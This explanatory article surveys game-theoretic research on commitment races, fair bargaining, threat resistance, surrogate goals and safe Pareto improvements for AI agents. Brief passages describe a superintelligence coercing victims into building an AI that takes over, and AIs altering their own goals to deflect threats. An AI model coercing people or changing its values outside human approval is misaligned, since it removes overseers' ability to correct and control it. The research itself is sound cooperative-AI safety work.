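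The principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would have under a fair one. Yudkowsky suggests that each player draw up a list of fallback outcomes, each slightly worse for both. Suppose two players have 200 points to share. She thinks a fair split is 100 each, and he thinks it is 97 for her and 103 for him. In each pair below, her share comes first.

| | Her list | His list |
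|---|---|---|
| Fair split | 100, 100 | 97, 103 |
| First fallback | 98, 99 | 96, 101 |
| Second fallback | 96, 98 | 95, 99 |
| Third fallback | 94, 97 | 94, 97 |

They meet at 94 for her and 97 for him, which wastes 9 points. Claiming more would not have helped her. If she had started from 101 for herself and 99 for him, with the same steps, they would have met at 93 and 95.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule, under which each player gets what the other thinks that player deserves. She would get 97 and he would get 100, wasting only 3 points. But her share would no longer depend on how much she thought he deserved, so she could cut his share out of spite or as a threat without losing any points herself. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she loses part of her own share for every point she tries to take from him. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalized the idea, giving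 each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

### Letting dice decide

Players often have no suitable fallback. In the ultimatum game, for example, the responder can only accept an offer or refuse it. Yudkowsky's later solution, in the online novel *planecrash*, is to choose randomly whether to accept an unfair offer. Children in the story divide 12 sweets, and a child who is offered five instead of six accepts slightly less than 6/7 of the time.

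With $10 to divide and $5 each as the fair split, suppose the proposer demands *d* dollars for herself. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, she expects *pd* dollars. She does worse than she would by asking for $5 as long as

*p* < 5/*d*.

A responder faced with a demand for $6 therefore accepts just under 5/6 of the time, or 83.3%. The proposer expects slightly less than $5, and the responder expects about $3.33. If the proposer demands $9, the responder accepts just under 5/9 of the time, or 55.6%, and expects about 56 cents. He would get $1 by always accepting and nothing by always refusing.

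*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) extends this to other games. The agent works out the fair result and tries to agree on it. If the other side insists on more, the agent gives in with a probability low enough that the other side does worse on average than it would have by accepting the fair result.

In Chicken, a fair result is the coin toss that gives the two drivers 2 each on average. Suppose one driver commits to going straight instead. If the agent swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver expects

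5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 105*p* − 100,

which is less than 2 when *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. The agent therefore swerves just under 97.1% of the time and crashes the rest. Its own expected payoff is 99*p* − 100, or about −3.83. That is worse than the −1 it would get by always swerving, but much better than the −100 of a certain crash.

All these cases follow one formula. Let *F* be what the rival would get from a fair result, *D* what it gets if the agent gives in, and *T* what it gets if the agent refuses. The agent should give in with a probability just under

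(*F* − *T*)/(*D* − *T*).

| | *F* | *D* | *T* | Agent gives in just under | Agent expects about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for $6 of $10 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 83.3% | 3.33 |
| Demand for $9 of $10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 55.6% | 0.56 |
| Four-round prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 14 | 8 | 66.7% | 8.67 |
| Chicken | 2 | 5 | −100 | 97.1% | −3.83 |
| Mechanical blackmail | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000,000 | 99.9% | −1,998 |

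In the last row, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and would lose $1,000,000 by carrying out her threat, so she gains nothing on average from a target who pays 99.9% of the time. This deters her only if she knows that the target will sometimes refuse. Paying 99.9% of the time is hard to tell from always paying, and a blackmailer who confuses the two will send her letter.

The formula also has to count everything the rival could gain, including after a refusal. Yudkowsky gives the example of a buyer who can make the same unfair offer to the seller next door. If a proposer who demands $6 can try a second responder after the first refuses, her chance of success rises from 5/6 to 35/36, and her expected payoff rises to about $5.83. To deter her, each responder would have to accept less than 60% of the time.

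### Does it matter who committed first?

Under Samin's rule, the agent's response depends only on what the rival demands and what would have been fair, so it doesn't matter whether the rival committed before the agent had thought about the game or a moment ago. Ann had planned to swerve once she worked out that Bob would lock his steering wheel. Under this rule, she would swerve with a probability of just under 97.1% if he locked it. Bob would then expect a payoff of less than 2 from locking it, so he would do better to toss the coin.

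This is why Yudkowsky argued, in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, that commitment races occur only between agents that react foolishly to a rival who seems committed. If someone demanded $6 of $10 from him, he would concede with slightly less than 5/6 probability. The rival would then get slightly less than $5 on average, and committing earlier could not raise that amount.

Samin would also have the agent ignore the rival's reasons. Even if the rival is a rock, the agent should give in only some of the time, because making an exception for rocks would lead it to face more of them. A proposer can use the same approach. If its counterpart refuses anything below $6, it can offer $6 just under 5/6 of the time and otherwise offer less, knowing that the counterpart will refuse.

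The agent gets this protection by deciding in advance how it will respond to every demand. Its standard of fairness must therefore be as independent of the rival as its response. A rival that can influence what the agent considers fair can gain a new advantage by committing first.

### What if both sides are sincere?

Suppose Ann honestly thinks she should get $6 of the $10, perhaps because she did more of the work, and Bob honestly thinks they should get $5 each. If Ann makes the offer, she asks for $6 and Bob accepts just under 5/6 of the time. Otherwise they lose the whole $10, so the disagreement costs them about $1.67 on average. Ann gets almost $5 on average and Bob about $3.33.

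If Bob makes the offer, he asks for $5. Ann thinks he deserves only $4, so she accepts just under 4/5 of the time. Each then expects about $4, and they lose $2 between them. Armstrong's rule would give $5 to Ann and $4 to Bob, losing only $1.

The loss grows quickly as their standards move apart:

| Proposer demands | Responder thinks the proposer deserves | Chance of a deal | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
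| $6 | $5 | 83.3% | $1.67 |
| $7 | $5 | 71.4% | $2.86 |
| $7 | $3 | 42.9% | $5.71 |
| $9 | $1 | 11.1% | $8.89 |

Yudkowsky thinks some loss is acceptable because the two sides are not at war. He doesn't try to harm someone who asks for $6, and refuses just often enough to make asking for the extra dollar unprofitable. The children in his story know that a refusal isn't a punishment, so nobody retaliates. When they are unsure what is fair, they sometimes offer an extra sweet to avoid a refusal. Over many games, they learn to agree on what is fair and refuse each other less often.

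A commenter on Samin's post worried about this last step. If agents never change their standards, they may lose almost as much in complicated dealings as they would by never giving in. But an agent that changes its standard after enough refusals may be exploitable again. Under the rule, a rival who demands $6 still averages almost $5, so it loses little by holding out. If the agent comes to regard $6 as fair, the rival gains a dollar in every later game.

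Samin replied that learning from refusals makes sense for human children playing together, who may be finding out how much effort a task takes each of them. An adult dealing with aliens probably shouldn't change its standard, and certainly shouldn't move it towards an uneven split. Keeping the standard fixed protects the agent from manipulation, but the agent takes the losses in the table for as long as the disagreement lasts.

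### What if a rival punishes the agent's idea of fairness?

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Martín Soto pointed out that a rival can use the same method to influence what other agents consider fair. Yudkowsky's agent responds to demands in a way that gives its rivals a reason to ask for $5. A rival could likewise respond to other agents' ideas of fairness in a way that gives those agents a reason to adopt its own idea.

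Suppose the rival wants others to believe that it deserves $6. It demands $6 from agents that believe this and $9 from agents that don't. An agent that thinks $5 each is fair accepts the $9 demand just under 5/9 of the time, so it expects about 56 cents. It would get $4 if it adopted the rival's standard. Punishing the agent this way costs the rival hardly anything, because the rival expects just under $5 from this agent with either demand.

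The agent can make punishment more expensive for the rival by refusing grossly unfair demands a little more often than it needs to. Yudkowsky's children do this, leaving a wider margin for worse offers. If the agent accepts demands for $9 only half the time, the rival expects $4.50, so the rival loses 50 cents by punishing the agent. The agent's average falls only from 56 to 50 cents. But a rival that expects most agents to adopt its standard may accept that loss.

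Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. He expects a sufficiently smart agent to act so that rivals gain nothing from being more sophisticated, and so that it has no reason to try this itself. If it met a rival foolish enough to compete this way, it could refuse any offer below $9, no matter how sophisticated the rival became.

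Soto accepted that a superintelligence could follow such a policy, but saw no reason to think that most would. The principle that agents shouldn't reward each other's sophistication is itself an idea of fairness, and agents may disagree about it just as they disagree about how to split money. A young superintelligence might think that most others will simulate it and adapt to whatever it does, in which case it should be stubborn. Its stubbornness may be bad for the rival, but an agent that refuses the rival's last dollar also loses that dollar.

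In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto wrote that there was no convincing argument that most superintelligences would arrive at ideas of fairness compatible enough to avoid waste. DiGiovanni raised a similar doubt about Yudkowsky's approach. Even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is an obvious outcome to agree on, one player could submit a program that accepts only an outcome barely better for the other than mutual defection. In games where the players' positions differ, several outcomes may look fair, and each player has to choose a program before knowing which one the other has in mind.

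### What if the rival can't be deterred?

Making a demand unprofitable doesn't help against a rival that has already committed to making that demand. DiGiovanni argued that a rival may have had the same reason to commit as the agent. It may have adopted a firm rule against compromise because it thought that compromising with others' demands would lose it bargaining power. Such a rival isn't necessarily stupid, since the commitment may have been worth the risk given its prior.

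Against such rivals, an agent still loses much less by conceding some of the time than by always refusing. Suppose a share *u* of the drivers in Chicken will go straight whatever the agent's policy is. The rest will go straight if the agent always swerves for committed drivers, and toss a coin if going straight doesn't benefit them. An agent that always swerves for committed drivers gets −1 against every driver.

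| Agent's policy towards committed drivers | Average payoff | Better than always swerving if *u* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Never swerve | 2 − 102*u* | 2.9% |
| Swerve just under 97.1% of the time | 2 − 5.83*u* | 51% |

Deterring rivals is therefore worthwhile for the agent even when half of them are undeterrable. The improvement is even greater in mechanical blackmail. Always refusing beats always paying only if fewer than 0.1% of the threats a payer would receive are undeterrable. If the agent instead pays just under 99.9% of the time, each undeterrable threat costs it about $1,998 on average, compared with $1,000 if it always paid. Deterrence is then worthwhile if fewer than about half of those threats are undeterrable.

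This works only if refusal costs the blackmailer a lot. If carrying out the threat cost her only $1, the target could deter her only by paying less than 0.1% of the time, and each threat it couldn't deter would again cost it nearly $1,000,000 on average.

Some defenders of fair demands expect agents that make them to do well and so become common. A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay argued that an agent that doesn't bind itself to such policies will end up with fewer resources. DiGiovanni replied that an agent gains by getting those who observe it to treat it better. If it had no chance to show a particular rival how it bargains, it gains nothing from a policy that would have influenced that rival. An agent's past success also doesn't show that its choices are so closely linked to a rival's that the rival will be fair because the agent is. And the argument that a rival should give way to an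 agent firmly committed to a fair split equally implies that the agent should give way to a rival firmly committed to an unfair one.

### What if the agent doesn't know what the rival wants?

To choose how often to give in, the agent needs to know how much the rival gains by winning and loses by fighting. Suppose a driver in Chicken would lose only 10 in a crash, while the agent would still lose 100. The agent must then swerve less than 80% of the time to make going straight worth less to the driver than the 2 he would get from the coin toss. If it wrongly thinks that the driver would also lose 100, it will swerve about 97.1% of the time, and the driver will average about 4.57 by going straight. Rivals therefore have a reason to pretend that they fear a fight more than they do, which is the reverse of ordinary bluffing.

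Samin advises an agent to refuse if it knows nothing about its rival's payoffs. If it knows something about them, it can give in with a probability low enough that it is certain not to reward the demand. In this version of Chicken, an agent that isn't sure which kind of driver it faces would have to swerve less than 80% of the time against both kinds, and would then average −20.8 against any driver who went straight anyway.

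A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* objected that the advice for unknown payoffs conflicts with the advice about rocks. If a boulder rolls towards your car, you know nothing about its payoffs, but you should still swerve. The same is true of an animal too simple to reason about your policy. The agent needs an exception for such things, which brings back the problem of disguised rocks.

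### Can there be a standard of fairness that threats don't change?

All these calculations require the agent to know already which result is fair. Yudkowsky assumed in 2013 that some "magical" method would determine this. Splitting utility equally doesn't work, because the scale on which an agent measures its utility is arbitrary. Doubling all of an agent's utility numbers doesn't change its choices, but it does change the share the agent gets from an "equal" split.

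A standard can also reward threats by taking them into account. The ROSE value, proposed on LessWrong in September 2022, is an attempt to avoid this. To see how it works, suppose that Alice can only pay money, while Bob can choose among three actions:

| Bob's choice | Bob gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | $40 | $0 |
| Work on a joint project | $30 | $30 |
| Sabotage Alice | $0 | −$100 |

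The joint project has the highest total, $60, so both standards recommend it, but they differ on how much Alice should pay Bob for it. The older standard, the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, gives each of them half the total, then adjusts the split by half the largest lead Bob could get over Alice. He would be $40 ahead if he worked alone and $100 ahead if he used sabotage.

| Standard | Bob gets | Alice gets |
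|---|---|---|
| CoCo value, without sabotage | $50 | $10 |
| CoCo value, with sabotage | $80 | −$20 |
| ROSE value, with or without sabotage | $40 | $20 |

Under the CoCo value, Bob gains $30 just by being able to hurt Alice. Under the ROSE value, Alice has to pay him only enough to match the $40 he could earn by doing what is best for himself. His ability to hurt her is irrelevant because he would gain nothing by using it. The ROSE value's inventor proved that in cases like this, where one player can only pay, it is the only standard that meets five plausible conditions. Two of them are that adding a costless button for harming the other player changes nothing, and that each player gets at least what it can guarantee for itself.

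When both players can act, the standard imagines a random choice of who goes first. ROSE stands for random-order surplus extraction. The player who goes first picks an action and pays the other just enough to cooperate rather than do what is best for itself. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the most that each player could get in this way by going first, and let *M* be the highest total they could reach together. Player 1 then gets

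½*M* + ½(*S*₁ − *S*₂),

and player 2 gets the rest.

The ROSE value still rewards some threats. Suppose Alice can set a trap that destroys whatever Bob earns by working alone but doesn't affect the joint project. If she goes first, she now only has to leave Bob the $30 he would get from the project. *S*₁ rises from $20 to $30, while *S*₂ stays at $40. Alice's share rises from $20 to $25 and Bob's falls from $40 to $35. She would gain no more if the trap also cost him $1,000, so she has no reason to make her threats as destructive as possible. The ROSE value's inventor later reported a successor that does not reward such conditional threats, but said much of it still needed work.

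A standard that gives no weight to harm can also seem harsh to people who haven't threatened anyone. A commenter imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away, so the ROSE value gives him next to nothing. He can protect himself by agreeing on a price before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, Alice would then pay $1.01. If there was an even chance that she wouldn't want the loaf, she could promise to pay $2.02 in the case where she wanted it.

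Even if all players adopted the ROSE value, they might still disagree. When players can't pay each other, a game can have several ROSE outcomes, and they would have to bargain over which one to choose. Each of these outcomes is at least as good for both players as tossing a coin and letting the winner pick any outcome that wouldn't make the other walk away. This limits how much they can lose, but agents that prefer a different standard can still clash.

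### Could an agent simply refuse to be exploited?

Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle commitment races well, but he wasn't confident that the artificial agents people actually build would. He also thought that every simple decision theory might fall short, and that a wise person with good tools might do better. As one example, he suggested an agent that maximises expected utility but has a nearly absolute rule against being exploited.

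Such an agent would have a detector for whether an imagined situation would count as being exploited. It would apply the detector to its plans while considering them and avoid any that triggered it. It could also revise the detector through moral reasoning, as a country might reinterpret its constitution. It would apply the detector to that reasoning too, so that nobody could persuade it to weaken the detector.

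The detector could deter unfair demands even if it missed some of them. If the agent detects and refuses a demand for $9 with probability *r*, the rival expects 9(1 − *r*) dollars, which is less than $5 whenever *r* is above 4/9. A detector that misses half of such demands would therefore protect the agent about as well as Yudkowsky's dice. It could also let the agent accept demands that are honest mistakes, some of which the agent would refuse if it used the dice.

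The difference is that a rival may find out which demands the detector misses. If it can simulate the agent, it can search for wording or a series of small steps that doesn't set the detector off, and then get $9 every time. Dice have the same weakness if the rival can predict them. Kokotajlo accepted the danger but thought that an agent facing such a powerful rival would probably be in trouble anyway. The detector could also treat any offer as exploitation if the rival found it by searching a simulation of the agent. The trick would then work only if the agent didn't know that the rival had simulated it.

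Kokotajlo would add other defences. An agent could put off thinking in detail about what hostile rivals might commit to until it had a better understanding of bargaining. It could also learn from the ideas of fairness that many human cultures have developed to help people with different interests get along. If enough agents had such defences, a bully would waste its resources and might unite others against it.

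DiGiovanni doubted that the detector would be robust, because it deters rivals who respond to incentives, but a rival may have its own nearly absolute rule against settling for a fair share. Kokotajlo answered that such a rival could hurt an agent that never gives in to threats, but couldn't exploit it. DiGiovanni agreed, but considered this almost true by definition, and thought the hard part was avoiding exploitation without too many damaging conflicts. Kokotajlo accepted that if enough rivals were already committed to causing harm, the drawbacks of defences of this kind might outweigh their benefits.

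Dai was less optimistic than Kokotajlo or Yudkowsky. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general decision theory, even informally. Dai thought it just as plausible that everyone would try to win the races by being as clever as possible, or would mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either. He had described properties that a solution should have, without deriving one from first principles.

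Dai also pointed out that people are bad at resisting threats, so artificial agents that learn from people or defer to them may be bad at it too. Kokotajlo compared this to kidnapping, which is fairly rare because governments suppress it, even though most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love. But Dai thought superintelligent exploiters could do far more damage than human ones. A human exploiter who wants its victims' labour has to keep them alive and fairly content, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that shares its goals and let that AI take over.

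DiGiovanni would leave the choice of bargaining strategy mostly to more capable AIs, and thinks people should concentrate on putting safeguards in place first. One such safeguard is safe Pareto improvements, which change how a game is played without leaving any player worse off. Kokotajlo agreed that people could leave some of the problem to later AIs, and thought those AIs could postpone parts of it too.

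## Can commitments be designed so that rivals gain less by exploiting them?

An agent can deter unfair demands by conceding to them just rarely enough that rivals gain nothing by making them. But this works only if the agent knows what would be fair, and agents with different standards of fairness still lose much of what they bargain over. Another approach changes what happens when bargaining fails, without settling who should get what. The best-known examples are safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave no player worse off.

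### Replacing a war with a quarrel

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Aliceland's choices label the rows, and its payoff comes first.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
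|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission it trusts, without knowing what the commission will do.

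The parliaments can agree to instruct their commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it gave each country −3. The commissions then face the same payoffs as in the armed part of the original game, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now send two unarmed leaders to claim the desert, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth what it was before.

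To state this formally, let *G* be the original game, *H* the new one, and Π(*G*) the outcome when the representatives play *G*. Then *H* is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if, for every player *i*,

*u*ᵢ(Π(*H*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*))

with certainty, where *u*ᵢ is the player's true payoff. The parliaments don't need to estimate how likely war is. They only have to assume that the commissions ignore options that are worse than another option in every case, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. If each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, which is an equilibrium, war breaks out once in 16 games and each country averages 0.75. The new instructions raise this to 1.

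Neither country gains by openly backing out. Each commission follows the new instructions only if the other has matching ones, and otherwise it sends an army to demand the desert. A country that backs out therefore gets at most 0, and every outcome of the new game gives it at least that much. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can reach any safe Pareto improvement in a program equilibrium if the original way of playing gives each player at least as much as the others could limit it to.

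A country can gain by cheating in secret. If Bobbesia's commission knows that an unarmed clash is really worth 1 and acts on this, it always demands the desert, and averages 1.75 against a commission that still demands it a quarter of the time. If Aliceland's commission foresees this but still follows its own instructions, it gives way, so Bobbesia gets 2 and Aliceland gets nothing. The device also doesn't prevent ordinary bullying. If Bobbesia would have won the desert in the armed game because Aliceland was sure to yield, it also wins it in the unarmed game.

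### Giving blackmailers something else to threaten

Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, apply the same idea to threats. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, an agent designs its successor to care about something new slightly more than about the agent's own goal. Threateners then target the new goal, so carrying out a threat doesn't harm anything the agent originally valued.

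Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 from a homeowner and threatens to burn down his $300,000 house if he refuses. Burning it would cost her $1,000. He pays 90% of the time, and she burns the house down when he doesn't, so on average she gains $800 and he loses $30,900. Now suppose he comes to care as much about a worthless vase in a guarded vault as he does about the house, and smashing the vase would cost her $990. He still pays 90% of the time, so she prefers to threaten the vase, which gains her $801 on average. His average loss falls to $900, not counting how much he minds losing the vase.

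The blackmailer still gets that $900. A surrogate goal protects its owner from most of the harm threats cause, but the blackmailer can exploit him as much as before.

The surrogate would invite more threats if he were readier to pay for the vase than for the house, because threatening him would become more profitable. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants a target to be exactly as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible threat against the real goal that is about as burdensome for the threatener to carry out. Even then, the surrogate must not be easier to reach, because a blackmailer who could never get near the house might be able to break into the vault.

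The owner also has a reason to fake his concern, since he loses nothing he really values if he refuses to pay and the vase is smashed. If the blackmailer thinks there is more than about a 0.06% chance that he is faking and will never pay, she does better by threatening the house. He can reassure her by choosing a vase that costs only $500 to smash. She will then threaten the vase unless she thinks the chance that he is faking is above 3.7%. But if his concern is genuine, she now gains $850 on average instead of $800, which makes threatening him slightly more attractive.

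An AI might avoid such suspicion by changing its goals and handing all its decisions to the changed version. Others would then have to verify only the change. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this as a question to investigate. It also notes that a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments.

### Does a cheaper conflict make agents bolder?

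An agent that no longer fears conflict has less reason to keep its demands low. This matters for *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), which studies agents that estimate what others will do and choose programs to maximise their own expected payoff. Its main device is renegotiation, in which two programs first make the demands they would have made anyway. If the demands clash, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they adopt it if their proposals match.

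Suppose one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If their commitments allow renegotiation, they still make these demands, but when the demands clash, they agree to fight for control without the device.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, each agent will choose to take part in an improvement that leaves nobody worse off than if they had given in completely. In Chicken with the payoffs used here, a driver who gives in gets −1, so two drivers who both insist on going straight could get −1 each instead of −100. For example, they could use a shared random signal that makes both swerve 99% of the time and crash otherwise, which gives each of them −1 on average. If they got 0 each instead, a driver facing a committed opponent would do better by insisting than by yielding.

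But even this fallback can lead the drivers to choose a worse pair of commitments, although it improves the outcome of any given pair. If *p* is the chance that the other driver yields, committing to go straight is now worth 5*p* − (1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 1. Waiting, with a coin toss if the other driver is uncommitted, is still worth 3*p* − 1. Without the fallback, a driver should commit only if *p* is above 97.1%, but with it she should commit however small *p* is. If both drivers commit, each gets −1, whereas the coin toss would have given each an average of 2.

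The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that could prevent this:

- Participation independence: the agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement.
- Foreknowledge independence: the agent makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't take part.

A driver who commits because she expects a fallback, and then goes straight no matter who the other driver is, satisfies the first condition but not the second. She will crash into any committed driver who hasn't agreed to the fallback. Researchers haven't settled whether agents need to meet the second condition.

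The theorem also assumes that agents commit independently, so it doesn't yet cover a rival who broadcasts a commitment first. It requires that agents can check how a rival's program would have responded to other programs, and that they don't expect rivals who opt out to bargain harder against those who take part. One of the paper's algorithms offers its fallback unconditionally. The Center on Long-Term Risk says this invites exploitation, because a counterpart loses little by renegotiating more aggressively. A conditional offer would probably fix this.

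The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that letting others verify an agent's decision procedure may also make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive.

In an agenda from April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two further gaps. First, as Caspar Oesterheld has pointed out, an improvement on the players' default strategies doesn't explain why they should start from those strategies. Second, early decisions may accidentally rule out improvements. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements.

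### Promises that others can check afterwards

The two parliaments have to know what each commission has been told to want, which may be hard to check even after the game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead studies improvements based on promises about behaviour, which others can check once they have seen what happened. It keeps the assumptions about useless options and about games with the same structure.

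One such promise is disarmament, which means giving up some of one's options. Suppose two robots share a resource. The first robot gains by stealing, so the second guards the resource, which slows both down. Their owners get payoffs of 1 and 2. If the first robot's owner rules out theft, the second robot stops guarding and both owners get 4. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, add that when both sides have to disarm, each must be able to verify the other's last step before taking its own next step.

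Another method uses token games, in which the players promise in advance what they will do after each pair of announcements, then announce moves that mean nothing in themselves. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which the players can also pay each other. In its version of Chicken, both drivers get −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, the swerver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose to concede, because swerving is always better for him.

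| Announcements | Original payoffs | What they do instead | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "straight" | −9, −9 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| First "straight", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | Second concedes, first pays him 3 | 5, 3 |
| First "swerve", second "straight" | 1, 5 | Second concedes, first pays him 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | Second concedes, first pays him 4 | 4, 4 |

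Every original payoff *v* becomes ½*v* + 2.5, so the drivers have the same incentives when choosing announcements as they had when choosing moves. They still crash some of the time, because the game keeps its structure only if a clash remains bad enough.

The second driver now depends on a promise. After he concedes, the first driver can keep the money, which gains her up to 5. He will see that she cheated, but this protects him only if she then faces a penalty of more than 5.

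Two games can be compared even if nobody can predict how either will go. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) imagine an outsider deciding which version of Chicken two people will play. The first version has a useless extra option, the second lacks it, and the third is the second with every payoff doubled and then increased by 4. If people play all three the same way, a player who would get *x* in the first gets 2*x* + 4 in the third, which is more whenever *x* is above −4. The outsider can therefore choose the third version without guessing who will swerve.

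The paper proves that if the third party may assume anything about how games correspond, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Under natural assumptions like the two above, simple rules such as chaining comparisons find every improvement that follows, and an efficient algorithm exists. All of this still relies on the assumptions being true of the players. A player who treats the third version differently from the first could make the choice a bad one.

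### How often can players find an improvement?

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine options per player. They recorded how often an improvement existed, how often only one player could gain from it, and how often both could gain but preferred different improvements.

| Players can commit to | Improvement exists | Only one can gain | Both gain, but disagree |
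|---|---|---|---|
| Changing their representatives' goals | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| A token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| A token game and destroying some of their own payoff | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| A token game and paying each other | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

Payments make improvements far more common, but in most of those games only one player can gain. The other has no reason to agree or refuse, and may demand something in return. Where both can gain, they may bargain over which improvement to adopt, which is the kind of dispute the device was meant to avoid.

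The game of Chicken used here, with payoffs of 5, −1, 0 and −100, allows none of these four kinds of improvement. Neither driver has a useless option that could become useful, and the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves already give the highest total payoff, 4. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a workaround for drivers who can trade with an outsider. The drivers promise to play one of those two outcomes whatever moves they announce, and to pay the outsider the difference between 4 and the total the announced moves would have given. They also pay each other so that each ends up with the payoff they would have received from the announced moves. The outsider buys this promise in advance, and the drivers split the price.

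The outsider gets 204 if both drivers announce "straight" and 4 if both announce "swerve". If each driver announces "straight" with the equilibrium probability of 5/104, the promise is worth about 4.10 on average. If the outsider pays that much for it, each driver's average payoff rises from −0.05 to 2, the same as with a coin toss, without the drivers having to agree that a coin toss is fair.

However, the outsider now profits when the drivers clash, so he must have no way to provoke a clash. The drivers must not make other commitments before the sale, since they could use them to raise the price by making a clash look more likely. The price also must not change what each driver believes about the other, which the drivers can ensure by keeping the price secret until they have played.

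### Revealing a secret only to those who won't use it

Agents may also fight because they can't safely prove how strong they are. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which one country offers another a share of a disputed territory. If the second country is strong but the first thinks it is probably weak, the offer is too low and they go to war. The second country could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences.

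Suppose the weak point is in one of two places. The first country gains 10 by attacking the right one and loses 12 by attacking the wrong one. Without inspectors, it would lose 1 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack either place. With inspectors, it knows which place to attack and can gain 10. The second country therefore keeps its secret, even though this leads to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a commitment device that reveals a player's secrets only to a counterpart whose own device will reveal its secrets and carry out an agreed deal. The device punishes any other counterpart and reveals nothing to it. They prove that players with such devices can reach any feasible result, including every efficient one, that gives each player at least what it would expect if the others punished it without revealing their secrets.

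This design blocks a rival who wants to inspect an agent and then attack it. It also prevents a driver in Chicken from bluffing about how much they fear a crash. It doesn't settle which deal to make, so two agents can still insist on different ones.

In the simplest version, a device cooperates only with the exact devices it expects, much as CliqueBot does. A more flexible version checks what the other programs do by running them. To keep the programs from running each other forever, it cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and a rival can exploit this. If *M* is the highest payoff in the game, the rival can gain at most

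*M* × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

or about 2% of *M* when ε is 1%.

Real agents might also reveal secrets stored in their programs by showing those programs to rivals. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they inspect each other and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. AIs from different developers might still be unable to understand each other's commitments.

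### Steering wheels that come back

The boomerang protocol is a proposal for dealing with commitments that agents make too hastily. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, and each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed time. Before then, each agent submits a sealed final decision on whether to withdraw. Only an agent with a later deadline may make its decision depend on the other's.

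In the protocol's version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, and the one who swerves gets −20. If they crash, each gets −100. Commitments become binding after one minute.

1. One second into the game, Alice commits to going straight. A second later Bob does the same, before he has seen what she did.
2. At 53 seconds, Bob submits a sealed decision to withdraw if Alice doesn't. At 55 seconds, she submits a sealed decision not to withdraw.
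3. After both deadlines have passed, they reveal their decisions. Her commitment stands and his lapses, so he swerves. She gets 10 and he gets −20.

When two drivers would each go straight unless the other does, the protocol has the later one yield. Bob could still refuse to withdraw. Suppose he thinks Alice will withdraw with probability *q*, and that if she does, she will swerve if he stays committed. Refusing is then worth 10*q* − 100(1 − *q*), while his conditional decision is worth 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*), so refusing is worthwhile only if it makes Alice more likely to withdraw. To prevent this, the protocol keeps decisions secret and lets anyone who learns one before the deadline cancel the commitment.

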